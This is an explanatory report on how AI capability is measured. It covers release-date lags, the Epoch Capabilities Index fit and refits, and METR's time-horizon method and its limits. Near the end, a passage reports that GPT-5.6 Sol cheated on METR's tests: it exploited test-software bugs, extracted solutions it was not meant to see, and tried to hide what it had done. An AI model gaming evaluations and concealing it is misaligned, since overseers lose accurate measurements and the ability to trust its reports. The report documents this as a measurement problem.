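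Release delays may well grow. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant expected developers to keep a large model for themselves and sell cheaper models distilled from it, partly because a public release would let competitors distill it too. The best public models would then be the distilled ones, which could fall further and further behind the best internal models.

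Economic pressure to sell the models could have the opposite effect, and one interview study is weak evidence of what companies will do. A change of a few weeks also matters little for a trend over several years, but much more for the lag between two developers. If two developers finish equally good models at the same time and one waits six weeks longer to release, that developer appears six weeks behind.

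### Systems that dates put in the wrong order

Ranking by release date leaves many pairs of systems tied or in the wrong order, even when the dates are precise and consistent. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, but Opus is more capable. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 together with six smaller models distilled from it, so all seven get the same rank.

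A newer model can also be worse than an older one from the same company. OpenAI released the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo three months after GPT-4. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) places it 12.6 points below GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a larger gap than the roughly 8 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers often release small models after large ones because users want something cheaper or faster, and ranking by date counts each of these small models as an advance.

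Trailing developers cause the same problem. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight systems performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. On its release day, such an open-weight system ranks first by date, ahead of every closed system released in the intervening months. Latent time-shift models avoid this by using the date only as a starting estimate, which test results can correct.

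### Plotting only the record-setters

Many charts avoid these problems by leaving out any system that did not set a record. This suits forecasters who want to know what the best systems will be able to do, but it also makes capability look more closely tied to date than it is. Record scores can only rise over time, even if most new systems are worse than the current leader. For the frontier models in Pimpale and colleagues' data, straight lines from date to PC-1 and to Elo each account for more than 91% of the variation. Because these fits cover only frontier models, they are weak evidence of how well date would predict the capability of a system chosen at random.

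Choosing the highest scores also favours systems with lucky results. Suppose five equally capable systems take a test, and chance typically moves each score by 2 points. On average, the best score will be about 2.3 points above the systems' true level. With forty such systems, it will be about 4.3 points too high. So if researchers test more systems every year, the record can rise without any real progress. Repeating the tests or combining many benchmarks reduces this error.

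The choice of early systems also affects the trend. The oldest system in a dataset automatically sets a record, because the dataset has no earlier system to compare it with. If researchers tested only a weak system from the first year, the trend starts too low and progress looks too fast. Pimpale and colleagues' frontier rule excludes a model only if a model released earlier scored higher, so a weaker model released on the same day as a record-setter can also count as a frontier model.

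### Measuring how outdated published evaluations are

Academic studies of AI often test models that are already old by publication. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Iacono chose the studies for variety, not at random, so these figures don't describe the whole field.

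Iacono calls this age "calendar distance" and distinguishes it from two other kinds of distance, which he did not measure. Generational distance is the number and size of the releases that have followed a model. Two models may both be 200 days old, but one may have three successors from its developer and the other none. System distance covers changes around the model, such as its tools, its access to search and how long it reasons before answering. Two studies can therefore test quite different systems under the same model name.

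Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models in published studies were behind the frontier in capability. Starting from 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026, they used a language model to find 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning or other applied fields. For each paper, they subtracted the ECI score of the highest-scoring model from that of the best model available at the time of testing. They preferred ECI to months since release because a count of months can't separate models like Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet.

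The median gap across the 12,668 papers that could be scored was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. The most common main model in papers from the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, which only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text reported. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Their median gap of 10.45 points rises to 14.84 if they assume no delay and falls to 3.83 if they assume a year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52. These papers may not be representative, since medical researchers state the date much more often than coding researchers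 do. It is fairly safe to conclude that the typical study tests a model behind the frontier, but the figure of 10.45 points is much less certain.

Dates also affected their estimate of how much researchers lose by testing a weaker model instead of a stronger one from the same family. For 4,014 papers, they found a stronger model in the family released within 90 days of the tested one, and the median gap was 12.63 points. In 2,588 of those papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are exactly 90 days apart in their data. OpenAI gives GPT-4's release date as one day earlier, which puts the pair 91 days apart and outside the limit. Correcting that date lowers the median gap to 8.54 points.

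## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining many benchmarks into one scale

Gringras and Salahshoor could measure in points how far published studies were behind the frontier because Epoch AI had already placed the models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI computes the ECI from 41 benchmarks and publishes the code. The method comes from "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", in which Ho and colleagues extend the linking calculation from a single bridging system to a table of 179 models.

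### Fitting 1,324 scores at once

Ho and colleagues took their scores from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself with a consistent set-up, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other scores come from outside sources, whose set-ups often differ from one model to the next.

The index excludes models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because they do little to link the benchmarks. It also excludes agents built for a single benchmark, such as the many specialised programs for SWE-bench Verified, because their capability estimates would be unrepresentative. That leaves 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing, and the average model has about seven.

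The formula given earlier for whole benchmarks now has 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes as unknowns. Fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1 leaves 253 numbers to estimate from the 1,324 scores.

The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, so every predicted score is 50%. An algorithm then adjusts all the numbers together to make this sum as small as possible:

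sum over all scores of (actual score − predicted score)² + penalty

A prediction that misses by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and one that misses by 20 points adds 0.04. The fit also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the estimated values, a technique called regularisation. Without it, a model that scored 100% on all its tests would have no finite capability estimate, since raising the estimate would always bring the predictions slightly closer to 100%. The fit takes a few seconds.

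### A trend that the fit does not assume

This calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so shuffling the release dates would not change any estimated capability. Ho and colleagues plot the capabilities against release date and find that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The calculation does not assume this rise, whereas the direct forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues include the date in the formula for the score.

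Release dates still influence the scale indirectly by affecting which scores exist, since researchers mostly run new models on new benchmarks. The straightness of the trend is less certain than its direction, because the distances between models depend on the choice of curve.

To see how much the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Replacing WinoGrande with a different benchmark to fix the scale also made little difference. The period matters more, as the main analysis starts in 2023 and adding about 100 older scores lowers the rate to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46).

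### Comparing predicted and actual scores

The fitted formula predicts each model's score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues compare these predictions with the actual scores using R², the share of the variation in actual scores that the predictions account for. The average R² is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

This is a good match for a method that gives each model a single number, but it is an easier test than forecasting because the method was fitted to the same scores it predicts. The averages also exclude benchmarks with few scores, where the predictions are hardest to check. Some of the errors follow a pattern. For example, Claude models do better on coding than predicted.

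Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. They compared the two with cross-validation, fitting each to nine-tenths of the scores, predicting the rest, and repeating this until they had predicted every score. The two did about equally well, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, so we can't tell from these scores which curve is right. Both values were calculated across all benchmarks together, so they partly reflect how well the fits capture differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

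### The anchors and the Bayesian fit

To fix the zero and unit of the public index, Epoch AI chose two anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If C is a model's capability on the raw scale, its index score is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

In the paper by Ho and colleagues, the two anchors have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65. One unit on their scale therefore equals about 24 ECI points, and their frontier rate of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 ECI points a year.

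Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change was made to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. Least squares finds the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fits best. A Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets, called draws, and sets that explain the scores better come up more often. Epoch AI reports a model's average capability across the draws as its ECI, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as its 90% interval.

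Each draw contains a capability for every model, so one can also count how often model A ranks above model B. This is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap, because some errors affect both models equally. For example, if a benchmark is harder than estimated, every model tested on it moves up the scale.

A Bayesian fit needs a starting assumption, or prior, for each unknown. For capabilities and difficulties, Epoch AI treats all values between −50 and 50 on the raw scale as equally likely. The fit estimates from the data how much the slopes vary. Like the older version, it assumes nothing about release date, compute or developer.

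The new fit also handles noise differently. Least squares treats a miss of 4 percentage points the same at a predicted score of 50% as at 95%. In the Bayesian version, the typical size of a miss depends on the predicted score μ and on a noise level s, estimated separately for each benchmark:

typical miss = 2s × √(μ(1 − μ))

When s is 0.10, scores typically differ from the prediction by 10 percentage points if the prediction is 50%, by about 4 if it is 95%, and by 2 if it is 99%. A benchmark with erratic results gets a larger s, so it has less influence on the estimated capabilities.

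Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can separate models over different ranges. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models with ECI scores close to 145, but it saturates sooner.

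A model needs at least four normalised benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% or 100%. The four-score minimum can delay the ECI score of a new leading model that scores above 90% on most older benchmarks, until it has enough results on harder ones.

### Which configuration counts as the model

Most current models can run at several settings, which differ mainly in how long the model reasons before it answers. An early edition of the index, covering models up to September 2025, gave each setting its own score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning and 138.1 with none. The 4.4-point difference equals about four months of progress at the recent frontier rate.

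One drawback of scoring each setting separately was that different settings had often been tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index at medium reasoning and 149.6 at high, although the high setting did better on both OTIS Mock AIME (91% against 87%) and FrontierMath (27% against 25%). The medium setting's higher index score must have come from the other benchmarks in the fit.

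According to the news site AIgazine, Epoch AI later switched to using each model's strongest result across all settings. One score per model is easier to read, and the best result is a reasonable measure of the most a model can do. It is less informative about how a model performs at its default setting. It also favours models tested in many settings, since the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high.

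Someone still has to decide which versions count as separate models. The September 2026 edition, for instance, lists GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), GPT-5.5 (158.7) and GPT-5.5 Instant (143.6) separately.

The software around a model can affect its score even more than the reasoning setting. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score.

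The two scores are 6.4 apart in log-odds. If the benchmark had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI and there were no other evidence, the model's ECI would differ by 30 points depending on which score was used, or about two years of frontier progress. In practice, the model's scores on other benchmarks would limit the difference. The ARC Prize Foundation treats only the lower score as a like-for-like comparison with other models. The higher score is for a different system, GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI's software for it.

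### Why old scores change

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score may shift even if nobody has retested it. For example, if a new model does unexpectedly badly on an old benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty rises, and every model's score on it counts for slightly more. The next table compares the early edition with the edition of 1 September 2026, using a model's highest score where the early edition listed it at several settings.

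| Model | Early edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.0 | fixed |

These changes come from new test results, new benchmarks and the new rule about settings, and the two editions don't show how much each contributed. The changes are large enough to affect conclusions about which model is ahead and by how much. GPT-5's lead over o3 fell from 5.8 points to 2.9, and Kimi K2 gained the equivalent of about five months.

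Changes in the anchors' results affect every other model's score. Suppose new data reduce GPT-5's raw advantage over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a tenth. The formula still assigns 20 points to that advantage, so each point now stands for a smaller raw difference, and all other distances on the scale grow by about 11%. If GPT-5's raw capability stays the same, a model at 162 would move to about 163.3 even if its own raw capability is unchanged. The effect is largest for models far from the anchors, including all the leading models of 2026.

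A refit can also shift models' scores in the same direction without changing their order. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led the index with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. Comparing scores from the same edition is therefore safest.

### An index whose versions are not linked

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes another widely used composite score, the Intelligence Index. The company also changes the tests in its index over time, but it doesn't link the versions through estimated difficulties. The values for GPT-6 Astra and two competitors on two versions show the effect. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the values on version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published those on the newer version on 9 September.

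| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

GPT-6 Astra's score fell by 8 points because the tests changed, not because the model became less capable. The change altered the models' relative positions as well as the general level of the scores. On version 4.1.1, Astra was practically level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1, but on the newer version it was 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Fable. No simple conversion can therefore turn the old values into the new ones.

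Artificial Analysis's page for the model gives yet another value, 57 at the maximum reasoning setting and 43 at the lowest. A quoted score from this index therefore needs both the version and the reasoning setting. Comparisons within one version are still useful.

Because the ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty, a harder set of tests doesn't automatically lower every model's score. Suppose an index is the plain average of four tests and a model scores 80% on each. If a harder test, on which the model scores 20%, replaces one of them, the average falls to 65%. An IRT fit would give the new test a higher difficulty, because other models also do badly on it, and the model's estimated capability would stay about the same. Changing the benchmarks can still affect the ECI, as the effects of refitting show.

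### Frontier scores and the rate of progress

On 1 September 2026, the four highest scores in Epoch AI's table were within 1.5 points of each other.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The intervals are about six points wide, so the table is weak evidence about the order of these four. It is much stronger evidence that all of them are ahead of GPT-5, the upper anchor at 150.

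GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The two records come from different editions, so refitting may account for some of the 8-point difference.

Epoch AI estimates the frontier rate by fitting a straight line to the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. All are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for the earlier, non-reasoning models. Extended to early November 2026, it reaches about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174.

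Fable 5.2 is therefore at the upper edge of what the trend allowed for. Bogaart and colleagues also describe its score as above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra. One model is not enough to establish a faster rate, particularly when its score is 24 points above the upper anchor. This gap is larger than the distance between the two anchors, so even a small error in the length of the scale noticeably affects its score.

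### Where the fit goes wrong

The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate while nearly all models fail it. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2%. If the benchmark has the slope of ARC-AGI, its difficulty is about 169, but if it has the slope of WeirdML, its difficulty is about 199. Scores near zero are on the flat part of the curve, so they are weak evidence for either value. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. When a benchmark's difficulty is overestimated, the first models that do well on it get ECIs that are too high, until more scores correct the estimate.

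A very difficult benchmark may be informative only briefly. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues used FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, as an example of a very difficult test. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it.

The weight of a subject depends on how many separate benchmarks cover it. A score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is an average over about 16,000 questions, but it enters the fit as a single number. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. Suppose a model's results suggest an ECI of 150 on one benchmark and 156 on another, equally informative one. The combined estimate is about 153. Splitting the second benchmark in two raises it to about 154.

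Question-level results would avoid this problem, because each question could count separately. Ho and colleagues used averages because they wanted to cover a wide range of tasks, and only averages are available for many benchmarks.

Adding several benchmarks on the same subject has a similar effect to splitting one. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Lee reports 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable 5.1. Adding mathematics benchmarks would therefore tend to increase Astra's lead on the general index, while adding software engineering benchmarks would tend to shrink or reverse it.

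Links between models are weakest where few of them have scores on the same benchmarks. In the September table, GPT-5.1 has a 90% interval 2.3 points wide, while the interval for LLaMA-7B, from February 2023, is almost 18 points wide (85.6 to 103.4), partly because LLaMA-7B is far from the anchors. Recent models can also have wide intervals. The interval for Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, runs from 140.5 to 157.8, so the model could be well behind or well ahead of GPT-5.

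Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain, which affects one of the more surprising results from Ho and colleagues. In the version with older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1 unit, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later step feel smaller, but also that the estimate for GPT-3 may be unreliable.

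The scores that developers publish for their own models are another source of error, because a developer can report only the benchmarks on which its model does well or pick a favourable set-up. Because most of the table is empty, the fit ignores missing scores, even those a developer left out because they were low. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

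Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this in benchmarks from 2024 and later. They compared nine benchmarks that at least one major developer had used to report results with ten that none had used. Capability estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher on average, equivalent to between two and three months of frontier progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference that large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the result could be due to chance.

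However, an average across all models can hide a larger effect for some developers. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index places these models too close to the frontier, and their true lag is longer than the four months estimated for early 2026.

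## METR's time horizon: a scale in human working time

The ECI's zero and unit are conventions, so a gap of 10 points means little without an example of two systems that are 10 points apart. METR expresses capability in human working time, a unit that people already understand. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the system can run. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

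### From timed tasks to a success curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. A few tasks take a full working day or longer.

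To get these times, skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR uses expert estimates where it lacks reliable timings.

Each AI system then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's later work. Every run counts as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to each system's results:

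chance of success = σ(slope × (log horizon − log task length))

This is the formula for whole benchmarks, with log horizon in place of capability and log task length in place of difficulty. The important difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, while the ECI estimates difficulty from the AI systems' scores.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Suppose its slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length. A 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 1.2 and the chance is 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings above it, and the chance falls to 23%. An 80% chance requires log-odds of 1.39, which the curve reaches 2.3 doublings below the horizon, at about 12 minutes. This slope is realistic because it makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was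 typically four to six times shorter.

The 50% chance of success at the horizon is an average over tasks, and a model's chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its horizon on the original tasks, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Running the same tasks again therefore adds much less information than running new ones.

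The slopes also differ between systems, so their order may depend on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. In work for METR, Alexander Barry tried giving all systems the same slope, which keeps their order fixed at every success rate. This version also predicted results on new tasks better.

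An hour on this scale is an hour for a skilled person who is new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If familiarity shortened every task by the same factor, all the horizons would shrink by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. The choice of people therefore affects the level of the scale much more than its trend.

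The unit also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons, and on video-understanding tasks, how long a task takes humans hardly predicted whether AI would succeed.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems. The table gives seven of these estimates, followed by two later ones. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

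| System | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
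| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | lower bound only |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation penalty of its fit. According to a METR research note from that month, the correction lowered the values of recent systems by up to 20%. The values in every row down to Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so the table slightly understates the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. GPT-5's corrected value should be between about 171 and 214 minutes.

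Kwa and colleagues originally found that the frontier horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240). The estimate depends on the starting year and the tasks.

| Systems released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| from 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

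The two figures in the top row match partly because METR kept its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The differences between the columns come mainly from the change in tasks. With the new suite, the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The shorter times in the lower rows could reflect a real acceleration in 2024.

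The doubling time converts a ratio of horizons into a length of time:

gap in days = log₂(ratio of horizons) × doubling time

Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times GPT-5's, a difference of 0.58 doublings. Depending on the trend used, that is 114 days of progress (at the rate since 2019), 76 days (at the rate since 2023), or 51 days (at the rate since 2024).

These comparisons are more reliable than the wide, overlapping intervals in the table suggest. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, and an unusually easy selection raises every system's horizon together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. The software that runs the tests also introduces error. When METR ran the original tasks on a different platform, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes while o3's fell from 94 to 78, although METR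 attributes much of this kind of change to chance.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula counts every doubling of task length equally, whether from 2 to 4 minutes or from 4 to 8 hours. If doublings are not equally hard for AI systems, equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in capability. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues more broadly that benchmark data may show which system is better but not by how much.

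Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption of equal doublings on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems. They replaced the straight line with a curve f that all the systems share:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log task length)

The curve is a spline, a chain of smoothly joined pieces, that can rise or stay level but not fall. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to Barry's shared-slope version, which they used as their baseline. In a fuller model, they also gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and accounted for similarities among tasks in the same family and among repeated runs on the same task. The similarity among repeated runs matters because in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent, as the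 baseline assumes.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the models by cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the 79 task families at a time. They scored the predictions in four ways, including the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome (1 or 0). They used each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both spline models did better than the baseline in all 12 comparisons.

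Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, released around the time of GPT-4. Most gains for individual systems were too small to distinguish from chance. The straight line and the splines give nearly the same curves for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis hardly changes the horizons of recent frontier systems.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so tasks in that range that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, and so is going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 units per doubling on the flat stretch and by 1 unit above it. Going from 3 to 30 minutes then requires 0.33 units of extra ability, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires 3.3.

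Horizons on the flat stretch are also harder to estimate precisely. With the same numbers, an error of 0.1 units in a system's ability doubles its horizon there, but changes a horizon above 30 minutes by only 7%. If horizons double every 131 days, two systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes are eight months apart, even though their success rates may be very similar on tasks of every length.

This warning applies less to METR's published values than one might expect. In a straight-line fit with a shared slope, the log horizon is ability divided by the slope, so it is an ability score in different units. That score depends on a system's results across all the tasks, most of which follow the straight line reasonably well. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their fuller model with two constants, they matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). Their re-estimated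 horizons matched METR's less closely.

METR's chart is a good ability scale even where its labels in minutes are wrong. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes in the published values represents about the same gain in estimated ability as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the published horizon of a system in that range may be far from the task length at which it actually succeeds half the time.

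### The ceiling of the task suite

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that the system mostly completes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. For the best systems of 2026, it has too few tasks longer than their horizons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The human times for long tasks are also less certain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

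A horizon estimated from so few tasks can be unstable, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a system's horizon depended only on five 16-hour tasks and a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length. Completing three of the tasks would give log-odds of 0.41 and a horizon of about 26 hours, while completing four would give log-odds of 1.39 and a horizon of about 79 hours. The real fit uses all the tasks, which limits the effect of any one of them, but the upper end of the curve still depends on a handful of tasks.

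The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is lopsided, running from less than half the estimate to more than five times the estimate. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not put a firm upper bound on its time horizon. Its apparent leap above the trend may therefore be real or a statistical artefact. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

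GPT-5.6 Sol caused another problem by cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested. It exploited bugs in the test software, extracted solutions it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. Its estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the cheating. When cheated runs count as successes, few failures remain to hold the curve down, so it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes about 30 hours.

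The two values are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR considers neither value a reliable measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's capability, but does not think the model is far above the existing state of the art.

METR has since extended its tests and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but systems do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks can allow the tests to measure longer time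 horizons, but success on open-ended tasks is harder to score, and calculating a time horizon requires a clear line between success and failure.

### Agreement with the benchmark scale

Ho and colleagues compared METR's horizons with their own benchmark-based capability scores, C, and found an R² of 0.85. Their conversion formula is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a C of 2.65, so the formula gives exp(3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58), or about 180 minutes. METR estimated 138 minutes on the original suite (interval 68 to 281) and 214 on the enlarged one (117 to 480). The formula's value is between the two estimates and within both intervals. This is only a mild test, because Ho and colleagues published the formula after METR had measured GPT-5.

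The two scales also give similar rates of progress. According to the formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of C, or about 4.5 ECI points. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a similar rule of thumb of about five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon. At Ho and colleagues' frontier rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double every 125 days. METR's own doubling time for systems released since 2023 is 131 days on the enlarged suite and 165 days on the original.

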